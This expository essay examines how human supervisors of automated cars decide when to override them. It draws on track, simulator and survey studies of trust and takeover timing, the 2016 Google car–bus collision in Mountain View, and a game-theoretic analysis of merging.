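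The researchers had tried hard to prevent this. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021), a later analysis of the videos of those 76 drivers, describes the precautions. Sixteen drivers received detailed written instructions and the other 60 had classroom training. They learned that the automation had limits, that they would have to intervene in some situations, including when an object was in the lane, and that they could steer or brake at any time. If they looked away too long or too often, they received a message to watch the road. Thirty drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel and received a reminder after five seconds without contact.

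The test car, a Volvo XC90, followed a robot-controlled vehicle at up to 70 km/h. The drivers could first see the object from the top of a crest, about 11 seconds before reaching it. The vehicle ahead then hid it until about three seconds before impact, and the test car gave no warning.

Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not reduce crashes. Nine of the 30 drivers with that requirement crashed, against 12 of the 46 without it. In the experiment that compared the two conditions directly, the median driver with the requirement began to steer 1.3 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.6 seconds for the median driver without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The type of object also made little difference to whether drivers crashed. They hit the stationary car, a balloon replica, in 8 of 30 cases and the bag in 13 of 46, although they showed surprise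 about two seconds earlier when the object was a car.

In the last two seconds, all but one of the drivers were looking at the road. Those who crashed showed surprise, took hold of the wheel and steered later than the others. About half of them never steered, a third never touched the wheel and none braked. Every driver who avoided the object had begun to steer at least a second before reaching it. Pipkorn and colleagues also cite interviews by Gustavsson and colleagues (2018), in which 95 percent of the crashers said they had expected the automation to act. About three-quarters had realized too late, or not at all, that they needed to do something.

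The drivers seem to have taken smooth steering and steady following as proof that the car could also handle obstacles. This was not a reasonable inference from its good record. The car had not met an obstacle in the half hour it spent behind another vehicle, and the researchers had told the drivers to expect trouble with objects in the lane.

Another explanation is that some drivers did not think much was at stake, since running over a garbage bag rarely does serious harm. They also knew that they were on a test track with a safety driver in the back seat, and may have assumed that nobody would let them crash. If a crash seemed only three times as bad as a needless override, the threshold for intervening would be 25 percent, and waiting would look sensible. The similar crash rates for the bag and the car count slightly against this explanation, but the car was only a balloon. The participants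 were also all Volvo employees, who may have trusted a Volvo more than other people would. The 28 percent is good evidence that a sizeable minority of drivers can still wait for the car to act even when they have been instructed and reminded and are watching the road. Given these limitations, it is not an estimate of how often drivers on public roads would make the same mistake.

### Whether high trust causes missed overrides

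After the conflict, each driver rated on a seven-point scale how much they had trusted the automation to handle it. Pipkorn and colleagues grouped the drivers by their answers and compared the groups.

| | High trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 46 | 26 |
| Crashed | 21 | 0 |
| First sign of surprise (median) | 7.6 seconds before the object | 7.3 seconds before |
| Hands on the wheel, for drivers who started with them off (median) | 1.2 seconds before | 2.4 seconds before |
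| Began to steer (median) | 1.1 seconds before | 1.9 seconds before |

The remaining four drivers gave middling ratings, and none of them crashed.

Drivers with high and low trust showed surprise at about the same time, but the low-trust drivers began to steer 0.8 seconds earlier, which at 70 km/h is about 16 metres of road. One would expect this pattern if trust delays the decision more than the noticing.

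Pipkorn and colleagues explain the delay by looming, the growth of an object in the driver's view as the car closes in on it. Drivers of ordinary cars brake when an object looms faster than they expect. Drivers who expect the automation to brake tolerate more looming first, because some looming is normal before the car reacts. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues (2019) on adaptive cruise control, which slows for traffic. When the vehicle ahead braked and the adaptive system failed without warning, its users were slower to brake than people using ordinary cruise control, who had no reason to wait because their system never slows for traffic.

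But there are good reasons to doubt that trust is the whole cause. The drivers rated their trust after the conflict, so the outcome may have influenced their ratings. Drivers who hit the balloon car may have said they trusted the automation because that explained what they did, and drivers who swerved in time may have concluded that they hadn't trusted it much. More than half of the high-trust drivers also avoided the object, so high trust was far from sufficient for a crash. No low-trust driver crashed, but with only 26 of them, a true crash rate of up to about 11 percent would be compatible with that result.

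Attention also played a part. Just before the object came into view, the drivers who crashed were looking ahead about 70 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for the others. An analysis by Tivesten and colleagues (2019), summarized by Pipkorn and colleagues, found that 70 percent of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead over the whole half hour. Among the high-trust drivers, those who crashed seemed to show surprise later than those who did not, but the difference did not meet the researchers' strict threshold for significance. Some of the drivers who crashed may have looked up in time to see the object but too late to judge how quickly they were approaching it.

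An experiment that sets people's trust in advance is a better test of whether trust affects intervention than one that asks about trust afterwards. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) showed 42 students videos of a simulated Level 3 car. Half of the students began each session with ten clips in which the car coped, and the other half with ten in which it failed. They all then watched 20 more clips, and the car failed in one, four or six of them (95, 80 or 70 percent accuracy). Each clip paused for nine seconds before the outcome, and the students chose whether they would take over. They also rated their trust after seeing the outcome, starting at the end of the first ten clips.

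The ratings followed the car's accuracy and, averaged over the 20 clips, did not depend significantly on whether a student had first seen successes or failures. The takeover choices depended significantly on the first ten clips but not on the car's accuracy. Students who had started with successes more often made the choice that fitted what the car went on to do. Since the car succeeded in most clips, this probably means that they more often chose not to take over.

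The timing of the two measurements may explain much of the mismatch. The students chose before they knew the outcome and rated their trust after they had seen it. In the 95 percent session, the average rating of those who had watched ten failures rose from 1.8 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale after one more clip. A rating that changes this much after one clip probably reflects that clip as much as any settled view of the car, whereas the choice, made mid-clip, drew on what the student had come to expect.

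Ayoub and colleagues provide some evidence that early experience changes whether people step in. However, their participants were students watching clips in an online survey, in no danger, and all the failures happened in bad weather, which may have served as a clue. In the track experiment by Russell and colleagues, drivers trained to expect more of the car were not measurably slower to respond. The claim that high trust causes missed overrides is therefore best supported in a narrow form, which is that drivers act later when they expect the automation to deal with the particular obstacle they are facing. A high score on a general trust questionnaire is much weaker evidence that someone will miss an override.

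### Overriding a car that would have coped

Drivers can override the automation needlessly as well as fail to override it when they should. Muslim, Abe and colleagues (2024) studied needless overrides in *What Makes Conditional Automation Drivers Decide to Intervene?*, using a simulated car that never failed. They tested 23 of their fellow researchers at the Japan Automobile Research Institute. The Level 3 car drove along a two-lane street at 40 km/h and came up behind a stopped vehicle, which it could pass only by using the oncoming lane. Each participant went through 12 versions of this situation, for a total of 276 overtakings.

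The system could handle every overtaking, but the participants did not know that. They knew it would not ask them to take over, and that they were free to intervene if they felt unsafe or disagreed with it. They intervened 57 times, in about a fifth of the overtakings. In another 108, they said they had wanted to intervene but held back.

| Oncoming traffic | Gap between oncoming vehicles | What the car did if left alone | Overrides |
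|---|---|---|---|
| None nearby | 36 seconds | Overtook without stopping | 8 of 92 |
| Close | 3 seconds | Stopped, waited and then overtook | 15 of 92 |
| Distant | 24 seconds | Stopped, waited and then overtook | 34 of 92 |

Drivers overrode the automation most often when a single vehicle was approaching from far away, although close traffic left far less room. Uncertainty may explain this. The automation clearly has to wait when cars are passing every three seconds and can clearly go when the road is empty, but the driver cannot tell whether it has detected a distant vehicle. Participants said they doubted the system's ability to detect distant vehicles, and some complained that the display had not shown oncoming traffic.

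About half of the overrides came while the car was approaching the stopped vehicle, before the driver could be sure what the car would do. Another 32 percent came as it moved into the oncoming lane. Some participants intervened because the car seemed to leave too much space behind the stopped vehicle, and others because it seemed to get too close. Several thought it braked too late or changed lanes too slowly.

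Muslim and colleagues conclude that participants took over because the system's driving looked unsafe to them, not because they wanted to carry out a manoeuvre that the system classed as unsafe. Impatience may have contributed more than this conclusion suggests. The car waited for the distant vehicle because the gap was too short for overtaking at its cautious speed of under 20 km/h. At 40 km/h the gap would have been long enough, and some participants said they were willing to take control when the system was too slow or cautious.

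By the threshold rule, many of these overrides were good decisions. When the participants drove past the stopped vehicle themselves, their sideways acceleration stayed within the normal range, so c was small. They feared a head-on collision, and a driver who could not tell whether the car had detected the oncoming vehicle was right to brake, even though the car had detected it. An override halfway through the manoeuvre, with the car already in the oncoming lane, would be harder to justify because c could be very large.

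General trust does not explain the pattern. Participants' average trust in automated vehicles rose from 3.69 to 4.56 over the session, even though they had overridden the car in a fifth of the trials. They expected the car to overtake the stopped vehicle in 83 percent of their answers, and most of those who intervened or wanted to also expected this. They believed the car could overtake, but many of them doubted whether it had detected one particular vehicle.

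The study's sample and design limit how far these figures apply elsewhere. All 23 participants were researchers at the same institute, with at least three years of research experience in automotive engineering, psychology or a related field, and only one was a woman. People who know how sensors fail may be quicker than ordinary owners to suspect a failure, or they may be better at recognizing when nothing is wrong. Each person completed 12 of the 276 trials, in similar scenes, so the decisions are not independent. Participants received no takeover requests and were free to intervene, which may have encouraged them to do so. The streets had no pedestrians or cyclists.

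On real roads, many overrides have nothing to do with danger. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026), which has contributors from Porsche, distinguishes mandatory interventions, which the system's design requires, from voluntary ones. It cites recordings of everyday driving in which most takeovers were voluntary and happened because drivers wanted the car to behave differently, not because of other traffic. Someone who takes over to go a little faster round a familiar bend gains from the override, so c is zero or negative and the threshold disappears. The paper proposes treating such interventions as feedback and changing the car's speed only on stretches where a driver consistently steps in.

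It is hard to infer distrust from the number of overrides, because a driver who intervenes ten times on the way to work may trust the car completely but dislike how it takes corners.

Some drivers go further and leave the automation off. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* reports interviews with Tesla users in which those who had experienced harsh braking for no visible reason were readier to disengage the automation afterwards. One user avoided the system for about a month after the car slowed from 80 mph to about 40 on an interstate in perfect weather. Drivers cannot override sudden braking before it happens, so leaving the automation off is the only sure precaution for those who fear being hit from behind. A month without the system may therefore be reasonable, even though by Laplace's rule one failure after 500 successes only doubles the estimated chance of another,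 to about 0.4 percent.

### Predicting takeover decisions

If researchers could predict when people take over, a car could anticipate both kinds of error. One such model, from *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues, 2021), has almost the same form as the threshold rule. In the study, 100 people each watched nine clips online of an automated car approaching a pedestrian, an obstacle or an oncoming truck in the next lane. Participants chose whether to take over before seeing how the car responded.

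The model assigns points to each outcome. When there is a pedestrian in the road, the automation earns 3 points if it succeeds and loses 9 if it fails, while manual driving earns nothing. A person has a 50 percent chance of taking over when they expect leaving the automation on to earn zero points on average. This happens when they put the chance of failure at c/(c + L), which is 3/(3 + 9), or 25 percent. Unlike the rule, the model allows for inconsistency, so someone who puts the chance of failure at only 10 percent is still predicted to take over about 14 percent of the time.

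Sheng and colleagues fitted two versions of the model to the choices. One kept a person's belief in the car fixed for each type of incident, while the other let it rise and fall with their latest trust rating. The version with trust fitted better, with a log-likelihood of −359 against −447. Over 900 choices, these figures correspond to a typical probability of about 67 percent for the choice a person actually made with trust included, and 61 percent without it. Trust ratings helped, but much of what people did remained unpredictable. The researchers also compared the versions on the same data they had used to fit them, which tends to favor the more flexible one.

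Whether people took over also depended on the type of incident. In the videos, they were most likely to take over for a pedestrian. In a follow-up, 22 people in a driving simulator also took over more often for a pedestrian than for an obstacle, and nobody took over for the oncoming truck. In the JARI experiment, by contrast, oncoming vehicles caused most of the overrides. The car in that experiment had to cross into the other vehicle's path, whereas Sheng's only had to stay in its lane while the truck passed.

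For ethical reasons, the online clips showed no crashes or near-crashes. Every takeover was therefore unnecessary, and the data cannot be used to test whether the model could predict a missed override. The researchers also chose the points, so the 25 percent threshold does not come from the participants.

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, used a questionnaire to ask 315 people in China how much they valued different combinations of a driver's decision and an automated system's advice. People rated each combination from −10 to +10, on the assumption that the advice was always correct. One task concerned a car that might be coming from the side at an intersection. When a car was coming, giving way scored 5.57 on average and failing to give way scored −3.96. When no car was coming, giving way scored 0.25 and driving on scored 2.77.

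With these averages, c is about 2.5 and L about 9.5 in the threshold rule, so people should give way when the chance of a car is above roughly 21 percent. This does not show that drivers accept a one-in-five risk of a crash, because respondents could not rate one outcome as 99 times as bad as another on a scale that ends at 10, and they were rating a written description while in no danger themselves.

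The ratings are more useful for comparing decisions. Zhang and colleagues had 54 people make choices in a simulator where the system announced its accuracy (60, 90 or 99 percent) and then gave advice. If a system that is right 60 percent of the time advises driving on, the chance of a collision is 40 percent, above the 21 percent threshold. At 90 percent accuracy, the chance is 10 percent, below the threshold. As the stated accuracy rose, participants yielded less often and followed the advice more, which is the direction these figures imply. But they still followed the advice less often than the system was said to be right. Their choices scored about 15 percent lower than the best possible ones when valued by the questionnaire ratings.

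They had no time limit and took 3.5 seconds on average to decide. The shortfall grew when Zhang and colleagues gave another 54 people a time limit, with the system at 90 percent accuracy.

| Time to decide | Shortfall from the best possible choices |
|---|---|
| No limit (all three accuracy levels) | 15 percent |
| 2.5 seconds | 24 percent |
| 1.5 seconds | 38 percent |
| 0.5 seconds | 49 percent |

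When rushed, people either followed the system's suggestion or picked the cautious option regardless. "I have no time to think but to press what I hear," one participant said. Participants pressed keys at a desk and didn't have to steer or see the results of their choices. The task was also easier than real supervision in one respect, because the system announced the problem and suggested an answer, whereas a driver gets neither in a silent failure.

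The drivers on the Swedish track had about three seconds after the vehicle ahead swerved to decide what to do and steer. Few people can assess an automated system's record that quickly, so they probably act on what they already expected. A supervisor could make part of the decision beforehand, for example by resolving to brake whenever the car has not begun to slow by the point where they would have. None of these experiments tested such a habit. It would produce more needless overrides, but it is still worthwhile when the threshold is near 1 percent and nobody is close behind.

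## Judging whether the other vehicle will give way

When a car approaches a broken-down vehicle, its supervisor only has to predict what the automation will do. At a merge or junction, the supervisor also has to predict what another driver will do, while that driver tries to predict what the car will do. Each may act on a guess about the other, and both guesses can be wrong.

### The Mountain View collision

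On 14 February 2016, a Lexus that Google had converted to drive itself was travelling along El Camino Real, a wide boulevard in Mountain View, California, with a test driver at the wheel, as state law required. The car had pulled over to the kerb to turn right. Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016), the project's report for that month, explains that the right-hand lane was wide enough for two lines of traffic, and that a car waiting in the middle of it to turn holds up everyone behind. Several weeks earlier, Google had therefore begun to make its cars keep to the right edge of such lanes, as human drivers do.

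The Google self-driving car stopped near the junction because sandbags around a storm drain blocked its way. When the light turned green, several cars passed it on the left within the same lane, as Pritchard reported in *Video shows Google self-driving car hit bus* (2016). A city bus followed them at about 15 mph. The Google car began to angle back towards the centre of the lane at about 2 mph, and its left front struck the side of the bus.

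Pritchard's *Google self-driving car strikes bus on California street* (2016) describes a collision in which both the car and its test driver wrongly expected a bus to give way. The car, a Lexus, had detected the bus and predicted that it would yield because the car was ahead of it. The test driver was watching the bus in the mirror and also expected it to slow or stop. According to Google's accident report to the California regulator, which the article summarizes, the driver did not have control before the collision. Google supposed that the bus driver had expected the car to stay put. Nobody was injured, but the Lexus lost a radar unit and needed a tow. It was the first collision for which Google accepted at least some of the responsibility.

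At 2 mph, a car covers about 0.9 metres per second. If the test driver had needed one second to react, the car would have taken about a metre to stop, including roughly 10 centimetres of braking. Reacting and stopping would have taken about 1.2 seconds, and Google's report to the regulator says the contact came about three seconds after the driver saw the bus. The driver's failure to stop the car was therefore probably due more to confidence that the bus would give way than to a lack of time.

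That is an inference from the speeds, not a finding by investigators. The remaining 1.8 seconds were enough to carry out a decision but may not have been enough to make one. Zhang and colleagues' participants, who were unhurried and at a desk, needed 3.5 seconds on average. A driver who had already planned to brake unless the bus slowed would have had time to spare, but one who began to have doubts only as the bus drew level might not.

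Chris Urmson, who then led Google's project, told Pritchard that the car had started to pull out and that "there was some momentum involved". But momentum adds very little to the stopping distance at walking pace or below, and the prediction about the bus matters much more.

### A game in which each side wants to go first

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, is a convenient way to describe this encounter. The car can go or wait, and the bus can go or yield. Each side would prefer the other to give way, but would rather give way than crash. The illustrative numbers below show each side's loss, counting a short delay as 1 and a crash as 100.

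| | Bus goes | Bus yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Car goes** | Crash: both lose 100 | Car loses 0, bus loses 1 |
| **Car waits** | Car loses 1, bus loses 0 | Both wait: both lose 2 |

*An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025) models motorway merging in much the same way. The automated car can either yield or merge, and the vehicle on the main road can either yield or accelerate.

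Two of the four outcomes are stable, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. In these outcomes, either the car or the bus goes and the other yields. The table doesn't determine which of the two will happen, so each side has to rely on what it believes about the other.

Let q be the chance that the bus yields. If the car goes, its expected loss is 100(1 − q). If it waits, it loses 2 when the bus yields and 1 when it doesn't, so its expected loss is 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Going is better when 100(1 − q) is less than 1 + q, which gives:

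q > 99/101, or about 98 percent

The same calculation applies to the bus driver, who should keep going only if they are at least about 98 percent sure that the car will wait. If each side is 99 percent sure that the other will wait, both will go and they will crash. Each choice is correct given the belief behind it, but both beliefs are wrong, and a high threshold does not protect against that.

The two sides also rarely have equal stakes. A scrape with a car doing 2 mph does little harm to a heavy bus, while braking is awkward with passengers standing in the aisle. If the bus loses only 20 in a crash but 3 by yielding (and 4 if both wait), its driver should keep going whenever the chance that the car will wait is above 81 percent. A bus driver can therefore reasonably keep going when much less certain that the other vehicle will wait than a car driver would need to be.

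Real encounters last several seconds, during which either side can change its decision. A model called Sequential Chicken represents this by having both sides choose repeatedly as they approach each other. In a controlled experiment, *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) found that the model could explain how pedestrians behaved in front of a real automated vehicle. This supports using the model to describe how people deal with such vehicles, though pedestrians in an experiment have different things at stake from a bus driver with a timetable.

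Liu, Sun and Tian (2025), in *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?*, describe a "face-off" at junctions, in which two vehicles repeatedly both speed up or both slow down without settling who goes first. This wastes time and sometimes causes a collision. Software can revise its plan many times a second, but they consider it unrealistic to expect a human driver to switch strategies several times in a short period.

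In this game, the supervisor can make the car wait when the software has chosen to go. This prevents a crash only if the supervisor's estimate of the chance that the bus will yield is lower than the software's.

### Why a supervisor who agrees with the car is a weak check

Suppose a car misjudges 1 merge in 100. If its supervisor's lapses are unrelated to the car's, and the supervisor misses 1 in 10 of its errors, 1 merge in 1,000 goes wrong. But suppose the supervisor makes the same wrong assumption about the other vehicle in 80 percent of the cases where the car is wrong. Even if they catch every other error, 1 merge in 125 goes wrong, which is barely better than the car alone.

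The next table assumes that the supervisor also misses 1 in 10 of the errors they don't share.

| Car's errors that the human shares | Merges that go wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 |
| 20 percent | 1 in 357 |
| 40 percent | 1 in 217 |
| 80 percent | 1 in 122 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

When the human shares 80 percent of the car's errors, perfect attention improves the result only from 1 in 122 to 1 in 125. Halving the share to 40 percent instead improves it to 1 in 217. A company that responded to such crashes with more cameras and stricter phone rules would gain almost nothing, because the supervisor is already watching and agrees with what the car is doing.

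Nobody has measured this share for real supervisors, and one collision isn't enough to estimate it. It could be high, though, because developers often want their cars to drive as people do. Google, for example, had taught its car to hug the kerb because human drivers do so. The test driver and the software also relied on much the same evidence, a bus approaching from behind and a car ahead of it. Waymo notes that human drivers misunderstand each other in this way every day, which makes the car's error easier to forgive but also means that a human is not much of a safeguard against it.

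Crash investigations confirm that people often make this mistake. *Crash Factors in Intersection-Related Crashes* (Choi, 2010) analysed a national sample of American crashes that researchers had investigated at the scene between 2005 and 2007. For each crash, the researchers recorded the immediate reason for the event that made it unavoidable. Among intersection crashes where this reason was attributed to a driver, 8.4 percent, or roughly 64,000 of 757,000 nationally, involved a false assumption about what another road user would do. Only failure to look properly was more common, at 44.1 percent. Another 5.5 percent involved a misjudged gap or speed. False assumptions were about four times as common in intersection crashes as in other crashes and were particularly associated with right turns at stop signs.

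These figures probably give only a rough idea of the problem. Each crash was assigned a single reason, so if a driver looked carelessly because they expected the other car to stop, the crash might have been counted as a surveillance error. The sample also contains only crashes, so it cannot show how often people make such assumptions and turn out to be right. Drivers rely on one another at nearly every junction, so the risk each time must be tiny, which makes the habit hard to unlearn.

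After the crash, John Simpson of the campaign group Consumer Watchdog argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Video shows Google self-driving car hitting bus in Silicon Valley* (2016) that a human needs to be able to take over when something goes wrong. That is sensible, though not sufficient, since the human in this car could have taken over but did not expect the bus to keep coming.

### What shows that another vehicle will yield

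Because the car was ahead, the software predicted that the bus would yield. But being ahead means little when the bus is moving so much faster. If the bus is 15 metres behind a car doing 2 mph and holds its speed of 15 mph, it catches up in about 2.6 seconds.

A better measure is which vehicle would be ahead at the point where their paths meet. *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (2023) used this measure in an experiment that set nine pairs of drivers on a collision course. The researchers varied the starting speeds and the headway the vehicles would have at the merge point if neither changed speed, aiming to predict from these who would merge first. However, the participants saw the scene from above, which makes positions and speeds much easier to compare than in a mirror.

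A following vehicle may close an open gap rather than let another vehicle in. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) classifies a following vehicle as yielding if it maintains or enlarges the gap in front of it while the other vehicle merges, and as not yielding if it speeds up or moves forward to close the gap. In one example, two vehicles in a row close the gap and overtake before the lane changer gets in ahead of the third. In lane changes after crashes, following vehicles were not yielding for nearly half of the total time on average.

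The gap in Mountain View was also small. According to Pritchard, footage from the bus showed that the space between the bus and the next vehicle ahead, a GMC Yukon, was only slightly longer than a car. At 15 mph, a bus crosses a six-metre gap in 0.9 seconds. The Lexus would have moved 0.8 metres in that time, so it could not have used the gap unless the bus braked. *On Social Interactions of Merging Behaviors at Highway On-Ramps in Congested Traffic* (2020) found that drivers typically finished a merge about five to seven metres from the vehicles ahead and behind. If those are bumper-to-bumper distances, a car five metres long needs at least 15 metres of lane.

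The same study compared courteous and rude drivers on the main road. The rude drivers tended to accelerate, but only after passing the merging car, when a supervisor no longer needs to judge whether they will give way.

**Changes of speed.** Slowing down is stronger evidence than position that a driver will give way, because the driver has already given something up. *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (2023) treats acceleration, speed and position as the means by which merging drivers communicate, but it analyses speed over time rather than raw acceleration because other drivers can perceive speed more easily. *TGLD* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a lane-changing system for automated cars, instead treats acceleration as the most observable and informative cue in dense traffic. Both may be right, because an automated car can estimate acceleration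 from its sensors almost at once, while a person looking in a mirror has to wait until the change in speed is large enough to see.

That wait can be long when the other driver slows gently. In *Would you trust a vehicle merging into your lane?* (2023), people rated a merging vehicle as more cooperative and trustworthy when it slowed at 0.5 metres per second squared than when it braked four times as hard. They also trusted it more when it began to slow after one second instead of three. But after a second of such gentle braking, a bus that was doing 15 mph is still doing about 14, so the yielding that people prefer is harder to recognize early. A supervisor who can't tell whether the bus is slowing should assume that it is keeping its speed.

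**Size.** After the crash, Google changed its software so that its cars would "more deeply understand" that buses and other large vehicles are less likely to yield. It had reviewed the incident and thousands of variations in simulation, but it published no figures on how often buses give way. The claim is still plausible. A spokeswoman for the transit agency told The Mercury News in *Google self-driving car hits public bus near Mountain View headquarters* (2016) that "the bus doesn't stop in an instant", and the unequal stakes in the game also support it. But the software change doesn't help human supervisors unless someone also tells them that buses are less likely to yield.

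Indicators show what a driver intends to do, but the driver may still do something else. According to Google's report to the regulator, the Lexus had signalled a right turn. A bus driver who saw it stationary at the kerb with its right indicator on had good reason to think it would stay there. Supervisors should therefore consider how their own car looks from outside, since the other driver will be using the same sort of evidence to predict what it will do.

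The other driver's opinion of automated cars can matter too. Pan and colleagues had 36 people drive in a simulator while an automated car signalled and tried to merge in front of them. Among cautious drivers who trusted the automated car, the median smallest time gap during the merge was 2.44 seconds. Cautious drivers who distrusted it behaved less consistently, and the gap fell as low as 0.84 seconds. A driver who has been careful may therefore become hard to predict once they notice that the other car is driving itself. However, only 15 of the 36 cases involved low trust, and participants rated their trust after the merge, so a close call may have lowered their ratings.

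Some developers want automated cars to display their intentions on the outside. Liu and colleagues examined whether such a display should sometimes mislead, for example by signalling that the car will go first when it is about to yield. In their model, a false message improved safety in 40 of 484 situations. If such messages became common, a supervisor would have to give even less weight to what another vehicle displays and more to how it moves.

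### Relying on the rules and driving defensively

Under what German courts call the principle of trust (*Vertrauensgrundsatz*), someone who follows the traffic rules may expect other road users to follow them too, unless there are signs that they won't. People can rely on this principle less around children and others who may not know the rules or be able to follow them. Under California's standard jury instructions, people may likewise expect others to use reasonable care unless they know, or should know, otherwise.

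The practical case for this principle is strong. A driver who slowed at every green light in case somebody ran the red would hold up traffic and surprise the drivers behind. Roads can carry as many vehicles as they do only because most drivers usually trust each other.

Driving instructors teach that right of way is given, not taken. The law determines who should yield, but it cannot make them do so. Defensive drivers allow for other people's mistakes and keep a way out even when they have right of way. In many collisions between bicycles and turning cars, the cyclist had seen the car and expected it to give way, as the law required.

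These two ideas conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different decisions. The principle of trust helps a court decide afterwards whether somebody behaved reasonably, whereas a supervisor has to decide beforehand whether a crash is likely. Being legally in the right doesn't make a crash less likely if the other driver hasn't noticed the supervisor's vehicle.

The principle also helps only people who have priority, and in Mountain View the car's claim to priority was weak. California law bars drivers from moving left or right on the road until they can do so with reasonable safety, and the bus was going straight. But an overtaking vehicle must leave a safe distance, and the car was ahead in the same lane, so Urmson had some grounds for telling Pritchard that fault was "not black and white". The transit agency concluded from the video that its driver was not responsible, though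 the agency was not a neutral judge.

Germany's road traffic regulations allow a road user to rely on someone else giving up priority only if the two have come to an understanding. This rule fits the case better than the general principle. The test driver expected the bus driver to give way, but the two had no such understanding.

A supervisor can therefore usually let the car drive on when it clearly has priority and nothing looks wrong, but if the car's plan works only if another driver brakes, the supervisor should want to see that driver braking first.

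### When waiting does harm

Caution causes problems of its own. A car that waits in the middle of a wide lane blocks drivers who could have passed it. Google's car was at the kerb because of a change meant to prevent this delay, but from there it had to merge back.

If both sides apply the 98 percent threshold and neither knows anything about the other, both wait. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes simulations of a two-lane roundabout designed to avoid this deadlock between lane-changing vehicles. If people learn that a car always waits, they can also safely go first every time. In heavy traffic the car might hardly move, and the drivers queuing behind it may start to take risks to get round it.

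Unexpected caution can also lead to rear-end collisions. Google's cars had been in nearly a dozen collisions around Mountain View since the spring of 2014, and in most of them another vehicle hit the Google car from behind. This is at best weak evidence that the cars' caution was to blame, because there was no comparison group and the drivers behind may have been inattentive. A supervisor should still consider a vehicle close behind before braking hard for one that might not yield.

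Where the car stops also matters. Before it enters the other vehicle's path, waiting only delays the car. Once it is partly across, stopping may force the other driver to swerve, and clearing the path may be safer. The supervisor should therefore decide before the car enters that path.

In Mountain View, none of these drawbacks was large. The car was at the kerb, where traffic could pass it, and it was moving so slowly that braking would hardly have jolted anyone. The bus had two sections, and such buses are usually about 18 metres long. At 15 mph, it would have covered the last 15 metres to the car and driven past in about five seconds.

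### Choosing a sign and a deadline

Before the car enters another vehicle's path, the supervisor can decide what sign would show that the other vehicle is yielding and by what point they must see it. If the sign hasn't appeared by then, they brake.

The supervisor's deadline for intervening depends on two distances. The first is how far away the other vehicle must start slowing to stop gently. At a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, this distance in metres is the square of the vehicle's speed in metres per second, divided by 3. The second is how far the other vehicle travels while the supervisor reacts and stops their own car, which takes about 1.2 seconds if that car is moving at walking pace. When the other vehicle is between these two distances, the supervisor can see that it is not slowing as it should and still has time to act.

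| Speed of the other vehicle | Should have begun to slow by | Last chance to start braking | Time between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | 15 metres away | 8 metres away | 1.0 second |
| 30 mph | 60 metres away | 16 metres away | 3.3 seconds |
| 45 mph | 135 metres away | 24 metres away | 5.5 seconds |

Slow encounters leave the least time for a change of mind, even though they feel safer. At 15 mph, the supervisor has about a second after noticing that the bus has not slowed before it is too late to brake. That is not enough time to weigh up the bus driver's intentions, so the supervisor has to decide beforehand which sign to act on.

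The distances are rough, and the rule will produce some needless overrides, because the other vehicle may only need to slow slightly and some drivers yield late and brake hard. If the supervisor's own car is moving faster than walking pace, it needs longer to stop, so the last chance to override comes earlier. A supervisor can't measure 15 metres in a mirror but can learn what three car lengths look like. No experiment has tested whether people who use such a rule share fewer of the car's errors, though it does replace the assumption that caused trouble in Mountain View, that the other vehicle would yield, with the opposite one.

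On El Camino Real, a widening gap between the bus and the Yukon would have been a suitable sign that the bus was giving way. The test driver would have needed to see it by the time the bus was three car lengths behind. Otherwise, the driver would have held the car at the sandbags with the brake and let the bus pass.

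## Taking control in time without causing a new danger

A supervisor who decides to step in still has to get control of the car and then handle it better than the automation would have. A driver may choose the right action but carry it out too late, or react quickly and steer into a vehicle they had not seen.

### The stages of a takeover

A takeover begins when the driver notices a problem or hears a request. They look at the road, work out what is happening, move their hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedals, and choose whether to brake, steer or do both. Finally they bring the car's speed and lane position back to normal. Schömig, Wiedemann and colleagues (2022), in *PADA-AD Test*, name four steps: perception, awareness, decision and action. In practice the steps overlap, since a driver may grab the wheel before deciding where to steer.

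Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023) timed several of these stages in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*. They put 32 people in a simulated Level 2 car on a country road. After almost nine kilometres without an error, the car entered a bend too fast for its limited steering and drifted into the oncoming lane, where another vehicle was approaching. A warning appeared about a third of a second after the car crossed the centre line. The researchers had based the car's behaviour on road tests of Volkswagen's and Tesla's systems.

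One participant, who had little confidence in such systems, was already steering by hand. The other 31 all crossed the line, 29 of them with their hands on or between their knees.

| Stage | Average time |
|---|---|
| From crossing the line to the first movement of the hands | 0.37 seconds |
| From that movement to the start of steering | 0.44 seconds |
| From the start of steering to the largest steering angle | 0.65 seconds |

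The total is about 1.5 seconds. Accident investigators usually assume 0.6 to 1.2 seconds for an urgent steering reaction by someone driving manually, and much of the difference is the time drivers take to return their hands to the wheel. After crossing the line, the drivers took 1.91 seconds on average to return to their own lane. The oncoming vehicle was 2.75 seconds away when they crossed the line, so a typical driver got back with about 0.8 seconds to spare.

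The experiment by Paula and colleagues does not quite support their conclusion that people are generally unsuited to monitoring partial automation if they have to recognize the danger themselves. Timing started when the car touched the line, and by then nobody could have kept it in its lane. A more cautious driver might have slowed down before the bend. The times are more useful as a best case, because the participants were 29 years old on average, had nothing to distract them and faced an obvious danger.

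### How much time the driver needs

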